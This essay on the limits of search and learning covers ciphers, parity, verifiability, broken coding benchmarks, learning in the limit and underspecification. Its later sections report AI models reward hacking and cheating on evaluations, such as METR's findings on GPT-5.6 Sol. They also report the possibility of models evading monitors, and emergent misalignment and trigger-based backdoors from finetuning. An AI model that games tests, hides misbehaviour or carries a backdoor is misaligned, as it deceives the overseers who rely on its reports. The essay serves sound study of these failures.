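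Unlike the bound on gradients, which covers only gradient methods, this argument covers every efficient method, including evolution and language models that write code. A language model can probably reproduce the code of a well-known cipher from memory, but it still has to find the key. Trying all 2^128 keys would take about 10^13 years at 10^18 keys a second. The argument assumes that these ciphers are secure, which nobody has proved for any of them. If they are, some programs are short, fast and easy to test, but no efficient search will find them from examples.

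### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite a much broader result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to argue that no search method can be good in general. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search in 1997. Suppose a search method tries candidates from a finite list one at a time, never repeating one, and uses the scores it has seen so far to pick the next. If we average over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, counting each way equally, all such methods do equally well after any given number of tries. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the version for learning, in which all methods perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems.

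To see why, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. If a method tries A first and A scores 1, four assignments remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and so does C, so the first score gives no information about the others and it doesn't matter which one the method tries next. The same is true at every step with more candidates. Averaged over all possible assignments, a method that heads towards high scores therefore does no better than one that heads away from them.

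The theorem depends entirely on that uniform average. Almost all assignments of scores, like almost all functions, have no pattern to find, so patternless problems dominate the average. The problems engineers work on do have patterns, because their scores come from a test that somebody wrote as a fairly short program, or from a physical world in which similar designs usually perform similarly. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves list results showing that free lunches exist in some settings, such as continuous spaces.

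Even if this reply is right, a method that beats another on some problems must lose by the same total amount on the rest. A search method can therefore beat random search only because its assumptions fit the problem. But the losses could all fall on patternless problems that nobody will ever want to solve, so the theorem doesn't prevent one method from being good at everything people care about. The theorem also counts only the candidates tried, not the time spent choosing them.

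Parity has an obvious pattern, so it isn't a case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Gaussian elimination fits that pattern exactly but would be useless for recognising a handwritten 7. Gradient descent can learn to recognise the digit but fails to learn parity.

### Supplying some of the steps

Gradient descent can learn parity if the training examples include partial results as well as final answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with pictures of straight lines, each sloping up or down. The network received several pictures at once and had to classify the number of lines sloping one way as odd or even. Trained only on the final answers, it managed one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the training also included the slope of each line, it succeeded with up to four pictures within 2,500 steps.

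The partial results for the parity of a hidden subset can form a tree. If the subset has eight bits, we pair them up and write down the parity of each pair, which gives four results. Pairing those gives two more, and the parity of those two is the final answer. Each result depends on only two earlier values. There are 435 ways to choose a pair from 30 bits, so the part of the gradient that identifies the right pair for each first-level result can be about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 33,000.

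Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that with these partial results a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, learns parity in a number of steps that grows only as a power of d. They also tried a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. It easily learned 32-bit parity with partial results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

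Later work extended the theory to transformers. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) concludes that transformers need exponentially fewer examples if the examples include the intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for the parity of all the bits, rather than a hidden subset. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update, from slightly more than d² examples, if it receives the correct earlier results at each step. However, their network contains a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so it only has to learn which two values to combine.

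In experiments with 64 bits and a subset of 32, a network that learned only from final answers made no progress. Including the intermediate steps in the training data wasn't always enough. One network had to build each step on its own earlier results. It improved on the steps, but its errors carried forward and it never produced a useful final answer. The networks that succeeded either received the correct earlier results during training or had a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were working.

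Wies and colleagues also proved a far more general theorem. Any program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length can be written as a circuit of simple gates, each with a few inputs. If the training examples show the output of every gate, a network can learn the program efficiently. This holds even for ciphers, but it is little cause for alarm, because a list of a cipher's intermediate values would practically reveal the key anyway.

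A procedure that search can't find from final answers may therefore be easy to find once somebody supplies its steps. But someone who can supply every step already has the procedure. For behaviours that nobody can write down, the more important question is how few steps search needs. Wies and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of partial results, regardless of d, could give a similar advantage.

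### How few steps are enough?

Revealing part of a solution can make the rest much easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of parities in which almost every link depends on three bits. If the model sees the solution up to the last link, it knows one of those three bits, and only a two-bit parity remains. The model can learn this parity from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the chain, which is too few to learn the three-bit parity.

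Training can also fail when only a minority of the examples show the steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest showed only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the models still did no better than chance when they always output the most probable next symbol.

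The models had learned the steps. When the researchers sampled responses in proportion to their probabilities, a quarter included the working and were right, and the rest were one-symbol guesses. A guess has an even chance of matching the first symbol of the working. So if a fraction q of the examples are worked, then after that symbol the model continues with weight q and stops with weight (1 − q)/2. Continuing is more probable only if q is above one third, which was also the threshold in the experiments.

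The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Worked responses are always right and guesses are right half the time, so keeping only the correct responses doubles the odds of a worked one. The share of worked responses would rise from 25% to 40% after one round and 57% after two. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the responses grew from one symbol to 50. In a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this works unless the worked examples are exponentially rare. The reward made the model use steps that were in some of the examples, and there is no sign that it would have found those steps without them.

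Once a network has learned the steps, it may not need to write them out. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) begin training with all the partial results in the tree, then remove them one level at a time, so that each layer of the network learns to compute one level. For a subset of 16 bits, this takes four stages. They prove that the network still learns from a manageable number of examples and then gives the answer in a single pass. The proof is for a simplified transformer with a built-in function for two-bit parity. The transformer can also look only at the levels below the one it is working on, so its design already reflects the shape of the tree.

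In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the steps with a series of easier problems. At first only one bit varies, then two, and so on. After each stage, the network's internal state becomes an extra input for the next, so it can build on what it has learned. With 10 hidden bits among 20, accuracy stayed nearly perfect through all 20 stages. It declined steadily when the network got the easier problems but not the extra inputs, and it stayed at 50% with neither. Their theorem assumes that each stored state matches the earlier answer perfectly and stays intact. That didn't happen automatically in the experiments, so training also returned to earlier stages whenever accuracy there dropped too far.

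This method is roundabout for parity itself, because anyone who can choose the inputs and see the answers can find the hidden subset by changing one bit at a time and checking whether the answer changes, which takes 21 questions for 20 bits. The roundabout method is more useful for tasks such as adding long numbers, which Gatmiry and colleagues also tested, because people can easily produce shorter sums without writing out the working.

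## Putting a test in place of a procedure

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9 by 9 grid in which some cells already contain digits. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, every column and every 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A program can check a finished grid by testing that no digit appears twice in any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and that the original digits are still there. This takes a few lines of code, and whoever writes them needs to know the rules but not how to solve a Sudoku.

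A program that solves a sudoku needs a method that isn't in the rules, so somebody has to think of one. If 25 digits are given, there are 9^56 ways to fill the other 56 cells, about 3 × 10^53, which is far too many to try. The usual method is to guess a digit, work out which digits it rules out in other cells, and go back to change the last guess when nothing fits. This solves a newspaper puzzle in a fraction of a second.

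### Checking and finding

For some puzzles, nobody knows a quick method that always works. In a satisfiability problem, the solver has to decide which of several statements to make true and which false, so as to meet a list of conditions such as

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Given a list of conditions on statements that can each be true or false, anyone can check a proposed combination by looking at each condition in turn. Finding a combination that meets them all can be much harder. There are 2^300 combinations for 300 statements, about 2 × 10^90, and every known method takes exponentially long on some lists of conditions. Three-colouring a network and solving Sudoku on larger and larger grids are equally hard, in the sense that a fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP problem. Most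 computer scientists believe that none does, but nobody has proved it.

If a machine can check every answer, nobody has to trust the method that produced it. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of quantum computers, which often make errors. These errors matter little when factoring a very large number, because an ordinary computer can multiply the factors together, and the quantum computer can try again if the result is wrong. The essay adds that people often use AI for work that is much harder to check. The programmer Tim Bray found mistakes in an AI-written biography of himself, many of which only he would have noticed.

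### What people can specify and what they can verify

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy used this difference to predict which work AI will take over. He wrote that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a task would be automated was whether somebody could specify the steps, as with typing and bookkeeping. This is close to Autor's account of routine work. For trained networks, Karpathy wrote, the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result.

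Karpathy argues that a network can practise a task if it can restart the task from the beginning, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. Chess meets all three conditions. Developing a drug for a slow cancer has a clear score, survival after five years, but every attempt takes five years and no patient can start again. Jokes are quick to produce, but no program can reliably identify the funny ones. Karpathy expects progress on tasks like these to lag, because it has to come from imitating people or from skills that happen to carry over from other training.

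By December 2025, he was calling reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks the major new stage in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). This training helped the models learn to break problems into intermediate steps.

His examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A website can measure viewing time, but more viewing may not be what anybody wants. The three conditions concern whether a score exists, so a task can meet all of them even if its score measures the wrong thing.

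### The record in mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished math problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. Some FrontierMath problems would take a specialist several days. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level.

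When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems then private. It soon solved the last problem, which no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

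Part of the rise may come from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Before then, a model that answered a faulty problem correctly could have been marked wrong. But even if the best model of July 2025 had been right about all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved at most 15 of the 43, or 35%. Most of the improvement must be real, and it is what Karpathy's thesis predicts. It is harder to say how much of it came from practice on automatically scored problems, because the models improved in other ways too.

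A reliable test doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks every step. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

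The test adds to the difficulty, because a model that found a correct proof but couldn't translate it into Lean would score nothing. An OpenAI model had earlier settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to include a proof of a deep result that the 18-page version could cite.

The same model can score 97.6% on one automatically checked set of mathematical problems and 3% on another. Karpathy has since put less weight on verifiability alone. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy now thinks nearly everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly affects the order. Karpathy also thinks a lot depends on which tasks the AI companies choose to train on. Programs can score both mathematics and software engineering, yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math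 benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads on the first and trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the second. The companies' choice of training tasks would help to explain this difference.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. This contradicts a simple reading of the thesis, on which AI should be well behind people at persuasion because no program can look at an argument and tell whether it will change somebody's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes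 of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as conversations with professional fundraisers.

AI can therefore overtake experts at a task that a machine can't score. The researchers used general-purpose models and instructed them to persuade by giving information. Much of the models' advantage seems to have come from writing quickly and knowing a lot, abilities they already had. They replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters.

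The result also drew on a small search, in which earlier experiments tested several strategies on people and found that giving information worked best. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a million attempts would take participants over 230,000 hours. Persuasion can be scored, but a machine can't produce the score quickly. The result is compatible with Karpathy's claim that verifiable work improves fastest, and it rules out the stronger claim that only verifiable work improves.

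The score also leaves out much of what people might want from a persuader, such as accuracy and lasting effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A search that kept whatever changed the most minds would therefore not favour accurate claims. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

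### Tests contain mistakes too

The June 2026 repair of FrontierMath went far beyond Tier 4. Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. Most of these problems have a single right answer. Software is harder to test, because there are usually many ways to fix a bug and the test should accept all of them.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description and the code and has to make the change without seeing the tests that check it. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to show that the change hasn't broken anything else. The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own solutions, so a correct solution that differs from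 theirs can fail.

OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict, and one required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for more than the description asked. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.

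OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the full 500. A model that passed everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Scores may therefore have been limited largely by the tests rather than by the models' ability. Some models did pass faulty tests, but every model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which it must have seen in training.

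OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

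The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of them all, at least 10% of the tasks are both broken and passed. Faults in the tasks can therefore go unnoticed as easily when scores are high as when they are low.

OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models failed because of bad tests, but others have also found fault with the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels that set "Flawed" after its own review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models passed without solving the tasks.

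In a search, a test that is too lax accepts a wrong program, while one that is too strict rejects good ones and makes the search take longer or never end.

### Why searches find the gaps

Suppose one candidate program in 1,000 solves a task, and one in 100 passes the test by exploiting a gap in it. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 solve the task and 1,000 exploit the gap. All 1,100 pass, so about ten of every eleven passing candidates are exploiting the gap. Trying more candidates produces more of both kinds and leaves the proportion unchanged.

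This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat. The search keeps whatever passes, and the test can't distinguish a solution from an exploit. In general, if a fraction s of candidates are solutions and a fraction e are exploits, the share of exploits among those that pass is

e / (e + s).

Harder tasks make this worse. If only one candidate in a million solves the task and one in 100 still exploits the gap, there are 10,000 exploits for every solution. An exploit may also be simpler than a solution, so a search that tries short programs first may reach it sooner.

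Training by reward can turn a rare exploit into the usual behaviour. At first, only 1.1% of attempts in the example would earn the reward. If training makes every rewarded behaviour more likely by the same factor, failures gradually disappear and exploits end up as about 91% of attempts. If the exploit earns a higher score than the solution, its share grows further.

Long before language models, researchers saw searches produce results that scored well on the test as written but weren't what they wanted. The blog AI Weirdness retells several cases from a 2018 collection. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to evolve to travel quickly evolved into a tall tower that fell over. In another, robots were supposed to jump, and the programmer measured the height of the robot's highest block, so the search produced very tall robots. The programmer then measured the block that had started out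 lowest, and the search produced a robot that kicked a long leg into the air.

### Eleven hours or 270

Reward hacking also makes finished models hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task can be before a model fails half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, counting an attempt as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

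METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks had no data left.

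METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, METR had to rely on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

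### How far the remedies help

One remedy is to keep some tests hidden. If a search never uses a test, it can't select for programs that exploit that test's gaps. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, for example, and has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of them were among Epoch's 20. Eight problems are too few to settle much, but there is no sign in these results that OpenAI's access raised the score.

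A hidden test can still contain errors, as FrontierMath's error rate shows. Hiding a test also works only the first few times engineers use it. If they try 1,000 programs on it and keep the best, they have made the test part of the search. SWE-bench hid its tests from the models, but its problems and solutions were public, and models learned some of them in training. OpenAI now recommends that experts write new tests privately, which is slower and more expensive.

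Adding a second test can help a great deal if its gaps are different. In the earlier example, ten exploits passed for every solution. If a second test independently lets through one exploit in 100, ten solutions pass both tests for every exploit that does. But if half of the exploits that beat the first test also beat the second, exploits still outnumber solutions by five to one. Two tests that run in the same environment, or that the same person wrote, may well share gaps. Adding tests also causes more correct programs to be rejected. If each of five tests independently rejects 10% of correct programs, only 59% of correct programs pass them all.

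Engineers can also repair the test whenever they discover an exploit. This removes the most common exploits first, but that may not be enough. Suppose one candidate in 100 is an exploit, and these exploits come from 100 different gaps, each used by one candidate in 10,000. After engineers close 90 of the gaps, one candidate in 1,000 is still an exploit, so exploits are as common as solutions. A repair can also open a new gap, as happened with the jumping robot, and software tests needed repeated repairs too. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but serious faults remained, and about 30% of its recommended replacement turned out to be broken. However, OpenAI thinks such faults are becoming easier to find, because AI agents can now run the tests and inspect the code for every task.

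Proof checking comes closest to a test without gaps. A checker for Lean needs only the rules of logic, and the same checker works for every theorem, so it is worth a lot of effort to get right. For the Erdős problems, Epoch uses a checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating, and Epoch expects false passes to be very rare. Most of the remaining risk is in the problem statements, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would pass. AI wrote 18 of the 68 Lean statements, and Epoch, whose staff aren't Lean experts, is still looking for specialists to review them. A program could also check AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method exactly, against a short definition. Ordinary software rarely has such a definition, so each task needs its own test, and each test has its own gaps.

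Penalising the exploits that engineers catch creates another selection problem. If a monitor catches nine exploits in ten and training discourages only those, the remaining exploits are the ones the monitor misses. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, and writes that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less. Those models might have stopped cheating or learned to avoid detection, and METR says ordinary testing before release can't show which.

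## What finite trials leave undecided

Mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line. With one point the disc stays in 1 piece, with two points there are 2 pieces, and three, four and five points give 4, 8 and 16. It looks as if each new point doubles the number, but six points give at most 31. As long as no three lines cross at the same place, the number of pieces for n points is

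1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

If a search for a program that counts the pieces tests each candidate on one to five points, it could return either this formula or the doubling rule. Both programs pass the test, and the test's expected answers are all correct.

Many other rules pass too. We can make one by adding c × (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)/120 to the doubling rule, 2^(n−1). The extra term is zero for the first five numbers and c for the sixth, so the sixth number is 32 + c, which we can make any number we like by choosing c.

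More trials rule out more programs, but many can still remain. Suppose a program must answer yes or no for each of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits. If it passes trials on 1,000 of them, the other 24 answers are still open, so 2^24 functions, about 17 million, fit every trial. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, infinitely many functions fit any finite set of trials.

### Settling on an answer without knowing it

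In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) asked what machines could do if they were allowed to revise their answers. His machine answers a question with a series of yeses and noes. It can change its answer any finite number of times, and the last answer has to be correct, but nothing has to indicate which answer is the last.

A machine like this can deal with the halting problem, which no ordinary program can solve. It first prints "no, this program never stops", then runs the program one step at a time and prints "yes" if it stops. The last answer is always right, and the machine changes its answer at most once. A "yes" is final, but nobody who sees a "no" can tell whether the program will stop later. Someone who always believes the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but as Putnam wrote, "we are never sure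 that we have the correct answer".

Putnam also worked out exactly which questions a machine can settle by trial and error. Each needs two mechanical checks on pairs of numbers a and b, one for yes and one for no. Some a must pass the yes check against every b exactly when the answer is yes, and the no check must work the same way for no. The machine tries the values of a in order, stays with the first that hasn't yet failed both checks, and gives the answer of a check it still passes. A wrong candidate eventually fails against some b, so the machine eventually reaches a right one and keeps its answer. Some questions don't have this form, including whether a program stops on every input, so even a machine that can revise its answers can't settle them.

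### Learning a language from correct sentences

E. Mark Gold published a paper on the same idea in the same issue of the journal, and in 1967 he applied it to learning languages. Johnson (2004) explains the result clearly in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. A language here is a set of sentences. The learner receives the sentences of an unknown language one at a time, in any order, with each appearing at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. Like Putnam's machine, it doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

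Gold proved that some classes of languages are impossible to learn in this way from correct sentences alone. Suppose language 1 contains only the sentence "a", language 2 contains "a" and "aa", language 3 adds "aaa", and so on. If the class also includes a language that contains every string of a's, no learner can learn every language in the class.

To see why, we can try to fool a given learner. We repeat "a" until it guesses language 1, then add "aa" and present language 2 until it guesses that, then move on to language 3, and so on. If the learner never guesses the language we are presenting at some stage, for example because it has decided on the infinite language, we stay at that stage for ever. It has then failed to learn that finite language, since repeating all its strings endlessly is a fair presentation of it. If the learner guesses the right language at every stage, it changes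 its guess infinitely often. Every string of a's then turns up, so we have presented the infinite language and the learner has never settled on it.

The question about runs of 7s in pi has the same structure. Suppose a machine reads the digits of an unknown number and has to work out which lengths of run occur. If it always guesses that the longest run so far is the longest there is, it never stops changing its guess when runs of every length occur. If it guesses that every length occurs, it may be wrong for ever.

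Strings marked as incorrect would solve the problem. The learner could guess the infinite language until it sees one, and then guess the language that stops just before the shortest incorrect string seen so far.

Psychologists and linguists have often cited Gold's theorem in the debate over how children learn to talk, since children seem to get little information about which sentences are ungrammatical. Johnson finds mistakes in how both sides have used it. The theorem is about classes of languages, not the complexity of each language, so it does not show that complicated languages are unlearnable, as some writers thought. Any single language can be learned by a learner that always guesses it. Even an infinite class is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence, because the first sentence identifies the language. The proof also covers every possible learner, including those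 with biases and limited memories, so others were wrong to object that children have these and Gold's learners do not. A bias can help only if the languages people actually speak form an easier class.

The theorem also sets a very high standard, because the learner has to end up with exactly the right language, whatever order the sentences come in. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan relaxed this standard by requiring the learner only to produce new correct sentences. They proved that, for any list of infinite languages, a learner can do this from correct sentences alone, without ever working out exactly which sentences belong to the language.

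### Observing how the program runs

Gold proved a similar result about programs. No single learner can learn every function that some program computes on all inputs, even if the learner eventually sees every input with its correct output.

The obvious method is to list all programs and always guess the first one that fits the examples so far. As in exhaustive search, programs that never stop are the obstacle, because the learner can't tell them from slow ones. It can't solve this by listing only programs that stop on every input, because no program can produce a complete list of those.

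In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) ask how much extra information would be enough. One answer is a known limit on running time. For example, if the learner knows that the right program takes no more steps than a fixed power of the input's length, it can rule out any program that exceeds this limit, and all functions computable within the limit become learnable from inputs and outputs.

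A learner can also settle on any computable function, including those whose programs don't stop on every input, if each example comes with a rough running time. Papazov and Flammarion imagine a robot that types an input into a terminal and uses its own clock to time the answer. The robot doesn't know how many steps the hidden program carries out per second, so it lists pairs of a program and a guessed speed. It crosses off a pair when the program gives a wrong answer or takes too many steps for that speed. The right program with a high enough speed is never crossed off.

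The learner can also watch the work being done, as a pupil watches a teacher at a blackboard without seeing into the teacher's brain. With a Turing machine, the learner sees what the head reads, what it writes and where it moves, but not the internal state that determines its next move.

None of this lets the learner know that it has finished. Papazov and Flammarion consider sets of examples that are enough to lead a learner to the right program and keep it there. They prove that no single procedure can calculate such a set for every program that runs in time proportional to its input's length, even when the learner can watch all the work. So even a teacher who has the program has no general way to work out how many examples are enough.

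The methods also take far too long, because they try machines in order of size and the number of machines grows rapidly. A Turing machine with n states and three tape symbols has 3n situations, with 9n possible responses to each, so there are (9n)^(3n) such machines. That is about 6 × 10^24 machines with 5 states and 4 × 10^58 with 10.

### Ten thousand clean trials

Engineers don't usually need a program that is right on every input. They would accept one that rarely fails, and for that, statistics can offer some assurance. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and each trial picks an input at random. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about

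3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the failure rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians call 3/n the upper limit at 95% confidence.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may also be zero, since the calculation gives only an upper limit. To bring that limit down to one failure in a billion uses, engineers would need 3 billion clean trials. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

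The rule assumes the trials are independent. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 situations with 100 wordings of each, and the wording makes no difference, they count as only 100 trials, and the limit is 3%.

It also assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed these trials. A program that fails 0.03% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 trials, so if a search tries 1,000 such programs, about 50 will have a clean record. We can correct for this by allowing for every program the search might have returned. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of up to k bits, and the limit for whichever one passes becomes

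(0.69 × (k + 1) + 3) / n.

For programs of up to 60 bits, the limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 45/n, so 10,000 such trials give a limit of 0.45%. For programs of up to 480,000 bits, the size of the handwriting network LeNet-5, the limit is about 333,000/n. LeNet-5 had 60,000 training pictures, so even a perfect score on them would give a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. We know that it misreads only about 1% of digits because its designers tested it on pictures it had not been trained on.

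The most important assumption is that the program will be used in conditions like those of the trials. Testing the network on new pictures of digits from the same source shows how often it misreads digits from that source, but not how well it will do with a different pen or scanner.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google studied this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of the same image network on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but when the researchers altered the photographs, for example by pixelating them, accuracy varied many times more between copies. They also found that networks for detecting signs of diabetic eye disease did equally well on photographs from familiar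 cameras but differed on those from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data.

Nobody could have used the ordinary test to choose the best copy, because all the copies scored the same. An engineer would have had to think beforehand of testing them on pixelated pictures or with a new camera.

The same can happen with goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so getting the coin and going to the far right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the network still steered the character skilfully past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

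The training levels never separated the two goals. This wasn't reward hacking, because the reward was correct throughout and the test had no gap to exploit. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this remedy depends on somebody noticing that the coin's position matters.

### Insecure code

Language models can generalise much further from their training examples than researchers expected. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions that the researchers chose to bring out the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. It praised violent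 dictators, for example, or said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the users said they needed it for a class on computer security. So the code alone doesn't explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The 6,000 examples fit both "put security flaws in code" and "harm the user whenever possible", and the model's behaviour partly matched the second. Testing the model only on programming would not have revealed this.

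In another version of the experiment, the assistant in the training data supplied insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker, and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.1% of the selected questions when the marker was absent, but with the marker it did so more often than the model trained on insecure code alone. Even after thousands of conversations without a misaligned answer, a tester who had never included the marker could not have used the 3/n rule to bound the rate of misaligned answers in conversations that contained it.

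Follow-up studies found the same effect with other training data. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI reported in the same month that further training on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the effect. This is promising if somebody has noticed the problem, but it might work less well on a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a marker, since training without the marker may leave that behaviour unchanged.

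### When a model can tell that it is being tested

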